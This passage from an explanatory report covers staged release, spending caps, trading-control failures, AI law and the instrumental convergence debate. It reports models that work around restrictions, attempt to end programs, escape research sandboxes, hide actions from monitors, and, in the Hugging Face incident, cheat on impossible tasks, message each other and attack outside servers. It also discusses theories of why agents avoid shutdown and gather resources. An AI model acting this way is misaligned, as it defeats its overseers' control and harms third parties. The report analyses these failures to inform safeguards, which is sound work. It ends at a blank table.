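If the number of daily runs rises by a factor of k after D clean days, this bound is 3k/D. It doesn't depend on the size of the stage, so after a clean week, going from 1% to 10% gives the same bound as going from 0.1% to 1%. To reduce the bound, an operator has to wait longer or widen the release more gradually.

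The 30-day wait is meant to be long enough to reveal a fault that affects 1 run in 10,000. A 95% chance of seeing such a fault at least once requires about 30,000 runs, or 30 days at 1,000 runs a day. At full release, the same number of runs would take about seven hours.

On average, three runaways occur in 30,000 runs, whether those runs take seven hours at full release or a month at the 1% stage, so a small stage does not by itself prevent them. It mainly helps when people are slow to notice the fault. If the first sign is a bill that arrives three days later, the fault causes an average of 30 more runaways during those days at full release, but only 0.3 at the 1% stage. Small stages also limit the damage from common faults. A new version that loops on every run would affect 1,000 runs on its first day at the 1% stage, instead of 100,000 at full release.

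A slow release also costs money. If the new version saves 20 cents a run, keeping it at 1% for 30 days gives up $594,000 in savings. That delay would be hard to justify just to catch a fault that causes ten runaways a day at $20 each. It makes much more sense if one runaway could cost as much as the DN42 agent's and nobody would notice for days. Good caps and fast alarms therefore let an operator release new versions more quickly.

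Before the first stage, the operator should write down the conditions for widening. These might include:

- no run that needed a person or a cap to end a loop
- token use at the median and the 99th percentile no more than 10% above the old version's
- no more runs reaching a cap than under the old version
- no servers, accounts or scheduled jobs left over after a run
- at least as many tasks completed

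The old version should run alongside the new one, with work divided between them at random. Otherwise, an ordinary change in the workload could look like a fault in the new version. Each stage should also have a minimum number of runs, so that a week with few runs doesn't count as evidence that the new version is safe.

Software can switch back to the earlier version automatically. If about 10 of the 1,000 daily runs normally reach a cap, it could switch back whenever at least 20 do so in a day. Chance alone would cause this about once in 290 days. A fault that doubled the usual number would trigger the switch on about half of days, so usually within two days. A person should still approve each wider release, since waiting another day is normally safer than expanding by mistake.

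Switching back works only if the earlier version can still do the job. The new version may have changed stored files in a way that the old one can't read, so the operator should practise switching back before the first stage. Switching back also doesn't end runs already under way or shut down the servers they rented, so the operator still needs the shutdown program described in the previous section.

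### Faults that small stages miss

Some faults take longer to develop than a stage lasts. A job that runs every three months won't fail in a 30-day stage, and neither will a password that expires after 90 days. The slowly growing loop between the two software agents would cost only about $17 a day after a month, which could easily be mistaken for normal variation. Increasing the share of use would not reveal the job or password faults. Testers can move a simulated clock forward, or start the agent with a copy of a year's stored data.

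Other faults appear only when many agents run the new version. Suppose the company whose agents fix software and file tickets introduces a new version of both kinds of agent. Each task that the old version handles causes 0.5 new tasks on average, and each task that the new version handles causes 1.2. If the company assigns every task at random and a share s goes to the new version, the loop gain is 0.5 + 0.7s.

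| Share on the new version | Loop gain | Total tasks from one original task |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 0.507 | 2.03 |
| 10% | 0.57 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 6.7 |
| 100% | 1.20 | No limit |

At the 1% stage, the old version still handles nearly all the follow-up tasks, which keeps the loop from growing. The total workload rises by less than 2%, even though the new version would cause a runaway if it handled every task. Once the new version's share of tasks passes about 71%, the workload grows without limit, so the step from 50% to full release crosses the threshold.

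The company could find this fault early by counting the follow-up tasks that each version causes. It could also give the new version all the work of one small team, so that follow-up tasks stay within that team. The gain within the team would be 1.2 from the first day, and the company could watch the loop grow while it was still small.

Direct contact between agents running the new version can be even rarer in a small stage. If the operator randomly assigns 1% of agents to the new version, both agents in a pair will have it only once in 10,000 pairings on average. Agents can also make contact when nobody planned for it. OpenAI had not enabled communication between agents in many of the training environments it used in May and June 2026, but the agents behind the Hugging Face incident found a way to exchange messages, which a test with one agent could not have revealed.

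Similarly, a new version that retries too often may not overload the system until it makes up most of the traffic. The operator therefore needs to run a full-scale load test, with simulated customers and play money, before the last stages of the release.

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

In 2026, OpenAI paused a general-purpose model for long tasks. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and only some of OpenAI's staff could use it. According to OpenAI, the failures that its tests had missed came largely from the model's persistence.

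Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction. This model often kept trying, and sometimes found a way around the restriction. In one case that took about an hour, so a shorter test would have missed the failure. In another failure, each step could look acceptable, but together the steps led to something nobody would have approved. This persistence is a risk for resource use because an agent that works around other restrictions may also work around a spending limit.

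During the pause, OpenAI built tests from the incidents, added the monitor that can pause a session, and trained the model to remember instructions for longer. To check these changes, it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model tried to end every program it was allowed to end when its commands stopped responding. The attempt failed, but it shows why tests should include unresponsive tools.

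In July, several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. The monitor was deliberately cautious at first, and OpenAI was adjusting it to interrupt fewer sessions unnecessarily.

The episode is good evidence that limited use can reveal faults that tests miss, but weaker evidence that the repairs work. OpenAI doesn't report the number of sessions, incidents or false alarms, so outsiders can't calculate an upper bound on the remaining failure rate. The replay used past failures that the safeguards were built to address, so the safeguards should do better on them than on new situations. OpenAI also acknowledges that a replayed run may not follow the same course as the original.

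OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports another gap in the new monitoring, which before August did not cover all the training and other runs in which models used tools. Staged release protects only the stages that someone is monitoring, and a model can act on the outside world before it is released to any users.

### Training pauses in 2026

Developers can also pause between stages of training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI cannot release a model that reaches High until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. At Critical, the safeguards must also be in place during development.

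In early August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it checked smaller runs for evidence of safe behaviour, much as an operator holds a rollout at 1%.

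OpenAI also changed how it responds to alarms. When its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

The new rules did not prevent the September incident in which the automatic stop failed. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet and communicate across barriers. OpenAI fixed these before resuming training. KTVU reports that during the pause OpenAI also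 halted the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over unauthorised behaviour.

METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate the safety of AI systems, found several more vulnerabilities at OpenAI in a review earlier in 2026, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

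Anthropic paused at an earlier stage, delaying pretraining of its next model, the long first phase in which a model acquires its basic abilities. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November. It is to last at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei said no particular incident had caused it. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that the company also postponed the full internal use of one advanced model and suspended the general release of new ones.

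The company will also wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to keep each model from immediately speeding up work on its successor, but it also gives staff time to find faults. Two weeks is short for finding faults, since nobody detected the false police tip from an Anthropic model for 72 days.

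Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check when training begins. It also notes that Anthropic released two updated models on 9 November. The objection about verification is a good one, but the delay is probably real, because Anthropic had already disclosed it in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

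The pause was also partial. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported on 3 December that smaller research projects continued and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Outside evaluators could more easily check the decision on whether to extend it if the company published specific conditions before then, as operators should before widening a rollout.

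## What trading rules and AI law already require

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to pause, but firms that let computer programs trade shares have less choice. For years, regulators in the United States and Europe have required these firms to cap what their systems can trade and monitor the results. EU firms must also be able to cancel their orders immediately, and must set limits on a new program before releasing it. Two expensive failures happened at firms already under such rules.

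### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its order-routing program made 4 million unintended trades in about 45 minutes, which cost the firm more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, gave these details in its order settling the case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

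Knight's program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped Power Peg from sending more orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

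Knight released the new code in stages, on a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The stages couldn't reveal the mistake because no real orders needed the new code until the exchange's programme began on 1 August. That day, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, so it kept sending orders for shares it had already bought or sold and turned 212 customer orders into millions.

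From about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no program enforced it. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, an average of almost $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a hard cap at $2 million would have taken effect within about a second. Knight's main monitoring tool depended on a person watching it. It didn't display the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

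Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system from the market, so its engineers looked for the fault while the program continued trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. This made things worse because the fault was in the old code underneath, which those servers then ran too.

The SEC concluded that a second person checking the release, or a procedure for following up the emails, could have prevented the loss. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a system used test data in live trading. It fixed that system but didn't check whether others could also send bad orders.

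### Citigroup's mistaken order

Unlike Knight, which had almost no working caps on its router, Citigroup's London trading firm had many caps in May 2022. That month, a trader there meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the trader had typed 58 million into the field for the number of units, each worth about $7,684, instead of the field for their value.

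The trader checked the total, but a price feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the right amount for a sale. The software then showed 711 warnings in a window where only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden, then clicked "OK" in a final window that showed the remaining value as about $196 billion.

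| What happened to the order | Value |
|---|---|
| The trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| The trader entered | $444 billion |
| Hard caps blocked | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected on arrival | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended during trading | $163 billion |
| Citigroup sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

The hard caps applied to each share separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares, so they let through hundreds of orders that were each below the limit. The $100 million cap on the whole basket was a soft cap, and it couldn't show the basket's value because of the missing prices. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard cap on whole baskets since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. That cap was 69 times what the trader meant to sell but would still have stopped the entire order, which shows that even a very loose cap can be enough if it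 covers the total.

Slow execution prevented a much larger loss. The trading algorithm divided each order into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day. When the trader cancelled about 14 minutes later, the algorithm had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion in orders it received, and the loss was $48 million. An operator could pace an agent similarly, for example by letting it rent one server every ten minutes instead of 20 at once.

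Monitoring was almost no help. The team that normally watched these trades was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A second team's system filtered out most of the alerts, and that team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far, but Citigroup had loosened the threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed the change.

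The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the British regulator responsible for the soundness of large financial firms, adds that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time but had not tested the path of an order through all of them. The regulator had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls in the preceding years. The two fines totalled £61.6 million, more than the loss at exchange rates of the time. Within two weeks of the error, Citigroup had added the $4 billion cap in London and lowered the cap on each share from $2 billion to $250 million.

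### What the trading rules require

The US rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), usually called Rule 15c3-5, covers brokers with direct access to a market. The EU rule, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), covers investment firms that trade by algorithm. The table compares the two as adopted.

| Safeguard | EU regulation | US rule |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on a new algorithm before its release | Article 8 | Not mentioned |
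| Immediate cancellation of outstanding orders | Article 12 | Not mentioned |
| Shutdown that doesn't disrupt the market | Article 14(3) | Not mentioned |
| Blocking orders that are too large or badly priced | Article 15(1) | Paragraph (c)(1)(ii) |
| Blocking orders that would exceed a firm's overall limit | Article 15(5) | Paragraph (c)(1)(i) |
| Automatic stop after repeated executions | Article 15(3) | Not mentioned, but (c)(1)(ii) covers apparent duplicates |
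| Live information for monitoring staff | Article 16(5), alerts within five seconds | Paragraph (c)(2)(iv), immediate reports of completed trades |
| Yearly review | Article 9 | Paragraph (e), with certification by the chief executive |

Article 8 is the closest of these to a staged rollout. Before release, the firm has to limit the number of securities the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it can take and the number of venues it uses. According to the regulation's preamble, these limits should be cautious and the firm should watch a new algorithm more closely than usual. The regulation doesn't set a size or minimum length for any stage.

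Article 12 requires "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all unexecuted orders at once. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one source without stopping the rest. The equivalent for AI systems is giving each agent its own identity. But cancelling orders doesn't reverse completed trades. Most of Knight's losses came from shares it had already bought or sold, so a kill switch would have helped only if someone had used it early.

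Article 15 is the most useful model for agents. A firm must count each order towards its limits as soon as it sends the order, much as a reservation counts a model call before its final cost is known. Knight's position limits did not count outstanding orders. Article 15 also requires the trading system to switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff switches it on again. A low limit on repeated executions would have stopped the invoice agent on Friday night.

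When a cap required by Article 15 blocks an order, the firm may override the cap only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Its risk managers must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it before the firm can send it. The US rule similarly keeps financial limits under the broker's exclusive control, so a customer who trades through the broker cannot raise them.

### Do the rules work?

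Both firms were subject to rules of this kind when they failed. The US rule had applied to Knight since 2011, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm's controls satisfied it. They had mostly listed the existing controls and checked that each one worked, without considering what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

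These cases show that a firm can formally comply with the rules and still have no cap where it needs one. They don't show that the rules are useless, because nobody hears about the orders that hard caps block, and Citigroup's error would have been worse without the caps it had.

In 2024, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators examined the limits firms place on orders before sending them. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had such controls, but that practices often differed between firms and were "not always robust". The briefing isn't binding, but a summary by the law firm CMS, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, says ESMA treats hard caps as mandatory and soft caps as strongly recommended.

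The briefing also settles who is responsible for an algorithm and when to retest it, two questions that are still open for agents in general. A firm that uses another company's algorithm remains responsible for it and must be able to suspend it without that company's help. A firm should also consider retesting an algorithm after retraining a machine-learning component or changing a risk limit. ESMA warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

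### Can a halt make things worse?

Exchanges also have a kind of kill switch for the whole market. If share prices fall by a set percentage in a day, a circuit breaker temporarily halts all trading so that investors can reassess. In the United States, a 7% fall triggers the first halt, which lasts 15 minutes.

A publicly known threshold may hasten the event it is meant to contain. An investor who expects a trading halt may sell early to avoid being unable to sell later, and those sales push prices closer to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with and without a halt. In the model, prices became much more volatile as they approached the threshold, which made a halt more likely. The paper reports that market data support these predictions, though a halt could leave investors better or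 worse off overall.

In March 2020, US markets halted four times. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body with an interest in defending the halts, found that prices stabilised after trading resumed and that traders tended to hold back just before a halt rather than rush to trade. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found more volatility just after reopening, but also more buying of the shares that had fallen most, and concluded that the halts helped. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold for a halt, but it couldn't compare this with what would have happened without a threshold.

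Circuit breakers did worse in China, where, according to *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, market-wide halts on 4 and 7 January 2016 failed to stabilise prices and delayed the market in finding a new price level. Individual investors dominate that market, so the result may not apply elsewhere. The magnet effect is therefore a real possibility but not a general rule. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) warns that weak methods make the research less credible.

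The same incentive could arise among sub-agents that share a budget, because each has a reason to spend first if it expects the others to use up the money. This is an inference from markets, and nobody seems to have tested it on agents. If it holds, it is a reason to give each sub-agent a separate budget. For markets, *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests a different remedy, which is to trigger halts based on volatility rather than a fixed price. This weakened the magnet effect in a mathematical model.

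### The EU AI Act

ESMA's definition of algorithmic trading includes strategies driven by machine learning, even when a person approves each order. An AI agent that trades shares for an EU investment firm therefore already needs hard caps and a kill switch. If the same agent rents servers, the trading rules don't cover the rentals, and the relevant law is the general law on AI.

The EU's AI Act applies most of its safety duties to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and safety components of products such as medical devices. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that its human overseers can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The article doesn't require the provider to find and stop everything else the system has started, such as rented servers or queued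 work.

Article 15 covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers have to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, and address any loops that remain. Many of the feedback loops that cause runaway use fall outside this rule. For example, the two agents that create software tickets for each other might produce no biased output, and their loop could grow without any further learning.

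Neither duty applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, they wouldn't cover most of the agents in this account, because downloading invoices and scanning a hobby network aren't high-risk uses.

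The AI Act does not limit how much computing power, money or energy a system may use. However, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. Many developers must also document a model's energy consumption.

### Shutdown provisions in US law

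California came close to requiring a kill switch in 2024. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that others had downloaded. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

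Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. This is a good objection when it comes to runaway resource use. An agent's costs depend on its permissions and how long it runs, and a cheap model with a cloud key can rent the same servers as an expensive one.

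A year later, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, including a loss of control that causes death or injury. It doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. The October 2026 federal guidance on shutdown and restart is voluntary.

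SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not limit resource use, and SB 1047 would not have done so either. All three concern catastrophic harm, so they would not normally cover an agent that bankrupted its operator.

### Why trading is easier to regulate

A regulator can write a clear rule for trading because an order's value is a single number that a program can check in advance. An agent's use of tokens, storage and accounts has no common measure. A dollar limit, for example, would miss a free second cloud account.

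Trading orders also pass through a few points where they can be stopped. A broker can reject an order before it reaches an exchange, and the exchange can halt trading for everyone. An AI agent, by contrast, can buy from thousands of companies, none of which can see what it has bought from the others. The closest equivalent to a broker is the cloud provider, but there is a separate debate, about far more capable systems, over whether cloud providers should have to control what AI systems use.

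Trading firms know roughly what they can lose, too. They can set a cap by comparing a position with their capital and with the largest past price falls. Someone who runs an agent that only calls a model can set a cap in much the same way, using the price list. For an agent that can open accounts or start other agents, the operator may have no past losses to go by, and the worst case depends on permissions the operator may not have listed.

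Some trading rules would work for agents with little change, such as requiring a second person to authorise any override of a hard cap. The yearly validation reports and certificates would be excessive for most small operators, and Knight's certificate didn't prevent its loss.

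## Why a capable system might acquire resources nobody asked for

Knight's program bought far too many shares, but it couldn't open a second brokerage account when it reached a limit. An agent with a web browser and a cloud key might find a way around its limit, as the laboratory agent did in the earlier example. Some researchers expect most capable systems to behave like this, whatever their goals, but others think the argument for this is much weaker than it looks.

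### The argument from usefulness

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that, without special precautions, a robot built only to play chess would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains why. The robot needs computing power to choose its moves, and money would pay for chess books and tutors. It also does better by acquiring resources early, because it can use them for longer and keep others from taking them.

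In 2012, Bostrom generalized this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many kinds of intelligent agent are likely to pursue certain things because they help with a wide range of goals and situations. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. In *Superintelligence*, he combined this with the claim that an intelligent system could have almost any goal. Even an AI whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would then often have a reason to acquire unlimited resources.

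An agent may acquire extra resources even if it doesn't value them for themselves, as long as it plans well enough to recognize that they would improve its score. Suppose the laboratory agent's score records only whether the simulations finish by Friday. One machine gives it a 98% chance of finishing on time, and twenty machines give it a 99% chance. If the score ignores rental fees, the agent does better by renting all twenty.

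### A theorem about keeping options open

Critics replied that people who make such predictions are projecting human instincts onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify the dispute by proving what ideal agents would do for most possible goals.

A small decision tree shows the main idea. An agent can go left, which leads to outcome A, or right, which leads to a further choice between B and C. Whatever outcome it reaches is permanent. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0, but we don't know which is worth what, so there are six possible ways to assign the values.

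| A | B | C | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Going right is best in four cases out of six, because two of the three outcomes are on that side. If the right branch led to nine outcomes instead of two, it would be best in 90% of cases.

The proof works by swapping rewards. Whenever left is best, A has the highest reward, and exchanging A's reward with B's makes right best. Every case that favours left therefore has a matching case that favours right. Turner and colleagues show more generally that if the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other, then for any set of rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour that side as favour the other.

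"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines an agent's power as the best result it could achieve from where it is, averaged over many possible reward functions, which assign a reward to each situation. If each outcome's reward is drawn independently, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, an agent that can reach only outcome A has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can still choose between B and C has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

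Shutdown resembles outcome A because it is permanent, while staying on usually leaves many outcomes open. The theorem therefore implies that, for most reward functions, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will avoid shutdown in many environments.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem describes optimal policies, which always make the best possible choice for the agent's reward function. It also assumes a finite number of situations and an agent that always knows which one it is in. Real agents make mistakes and see only part of their surroundings. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to apply to such agents too, but they don't prove this.

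The environment also needs the right symmetry, which a penalty can break. Suppose going right in the tree always carries a 6-point penalty. Right is then best only when A is worth 0, which is two cases out of six, so left is now best for most reward functions. Swapping the rewards of A and B no longer always reverses the decision, because the penalty stays on the right. For example, if A, B and C are worth 10, 5 and 0, left is best both before and after the swap. The paper includes an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions.

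"Most" refers to a count that weights every rearrangement equally, not to the probability that a real system will seek power. If a developer chose rewards so that A was best 90% of the time, an optimal agent would go left 90% of the time, even though four of the six rearrangements favour right. The paper acknowledges that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but says it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

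Finally, the theorem is about options rather than resources such as servers or money. The claim that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense is a conjecture in the paper, and it covers only agents that value the distant future almost as much as the present.

### Extending the result to trained agents

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that agents choose optimally. It requires only that the agent's way of deciding be retargetable, meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. Several very different decision rules meet this condition in the tree above.

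| How the agent decides | How often it reaches B or C |
|---|---|
| It picks the outcome with the highest reward | In 4 of 6 cases |
| It picks an outcome at random | Two-thirds of the time |
| It has a dial with six settings and picks A only on setting 1 | On 5 of 6 settings |
| It always picks A | Never |

Every rule except the last is retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli also show a stronger result, that if n different swaps redirect the agent, at least n times as many settings favour the larger set as the smaller one. The tree has two such swaps, A with B and A with C, which matches the ratio of four to two.

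"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" argues that more powerful training methods will be easier to redirect by changing the reward, so the tendency to seek power should become stronger. This is plausible, since a training method is useful partly because developers can point it at many tasks. But the result is weaker evidence of a drive for power than the title suggests, because an agent that pursues nothing and picks outcomes at random also meets the paper's condition.

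The count still treats all settings equally, even though a developer who trains an agent to return every server it rents is deliberately choosing unusual ones. Turner and Tadepalli add that training on a reward doesn't necessarily produce a model that aims for that reward, so we may not be able to predict what the model will pursue from the reward function. Their theorem is a good reason to test trained agents for resource acquisition, but we can't use it to estimate how many of them will acquire resources.

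### Useful to have, but not always worth getting

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that Bostrom moves too quickly from the claim that resources would be useful to the claim that an agent would pursue them. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one because the effort and risk of failure are too great. Similarly, an AI whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery if it stopped to gather resources.

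Gallow then examines what an ideally rational agent would do if its desires were random. These desires can be about any detail of the world, including the agent's own actions. The agent is equally likely to prefer either of two options with different consequences, so if it had to choose between renting a server and not renting one, it would be equally likely to do either.

Gallow does find some biases when an agent has more than two options or makes a series of choices. The agent is somewhat more likely to choose actions with predictable results. In one example with three options, the chances are 38%, 33% and 29% instead of a third each. In many decisions, the agent is also more likely to keep its present desires than to change them. It also favours choices that lead to more choices later, which agrees with the decision tree.

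An agent that favours having more choices won't necessarily gain resources or even survive. Gallow describes an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. An agent with random desires may well play, because that branch contains more choices. Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources and concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is mostly false.

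The disagreement depends largely on what an agent can care about. The agent in the decision tree cares only about the final outcome, while an agent in Gallow's model can also care about how it got there, and its random desires are as likely to oppose renting machines as to favour it. In practice, people usually score agents mainly on outcomes, as in the tree. The laboratory agent, for example, is scored on whether the simulations finished, regardless of how many machines it used. People also tend to give agents tasks that computing power helps with. Assuming random desires therefore probably understates how likely such agents are to seek resources, although it also ignores the training that developers use to keep agents within their instructions.

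The point about costs is strong for the milk delivery and for anyone hoping to become a billionaire, but weaker for an agent with a cloud key, which can rent a server in a single step. Some people have told Gallow that acquiring resources would cost a superintelligence very little. He replies that this assumes something about the agent's desires, because a cost is something the agent doesn't want. He is right about an agent with unknown desires, but the time and computing needed to rent a server don't depend on desires. A developer can also decide what counts as a cost, as in the earlier section on prices.

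### Other objections

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that a program's goal has meaning only within the set of possibilities its designers gave it to search. A chess program searches chess moves, so more computing power would never lead it to rob a bank. This is a good reply to the chess example if the robot contains only an ordinary chess program. It doesn't help much with today's agents, whose possible actions include running code, browsing the web, renting servers and, in the AI Scientist's case, editing its own time limit.

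Bostrom's argument for instrumental convergence needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* considers two leading kinds of account and concludes that neither supports the dangerous version of the thesis. For an agent with a measurable task, promoting the goal can be defined well enough as raising the chance of success, so the objection matters more for claims about every possible goal.

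*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rational agents need not preserve their goals. This bears indirectly on hoarding, because saving resources for next year serves an agent's present goal only if the agent still has that goal next year.

Despite these criticisms, a narrower claim is easier to defend, which is that an agent has a reason to acquire a resource when doing so helps with its current task and lowers its score little or not at all. Experiments are needed to determine how often trained models act on that reason.

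### Ability and inclination

A model may be able to acquire resources without being inclined to. To keep itself running without its operator, an agent would need a computer, a way to pay for it and a copy of itself. The copy could be just the agent's program, which calls the model through an access key, or it could be the model itself, whose files the provider normally holds. Revoking the key would stop the program from using the model, but it wouldn't stop a copy of the model running on another computer.

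An evaluation can test these steps separately in a simulation. Suppose an agent has to open an account, pay for a server, install a copy and keep it running, and it succeeds at each step 70% of the time. It would complete all four in about 24% of attempts. With ten independent attempts, it would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. A test that allows only one attempt could therefore make the agent look much less capable than it would be in practice.

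Success would still show only that the agent can do this when told to. To measure the agent's inclination, the evaluator has to give it an ordinary task, make extra resources available, and see whether it takes them.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is evidence about both. The most detailed outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research. They studied about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the models' written reasoning.

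OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability. An estimated 30% to 40% of the test's targets were impossible to attack in the way the instructions required. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They gained control of some of its servers and read private data. They also obtained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems.

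The agents were therefore able to obtain computing power, passwords and data that nobody had given them. The incident is much weaker evidence about whether they could earn money or copy their own models.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify why 100 of the agents joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
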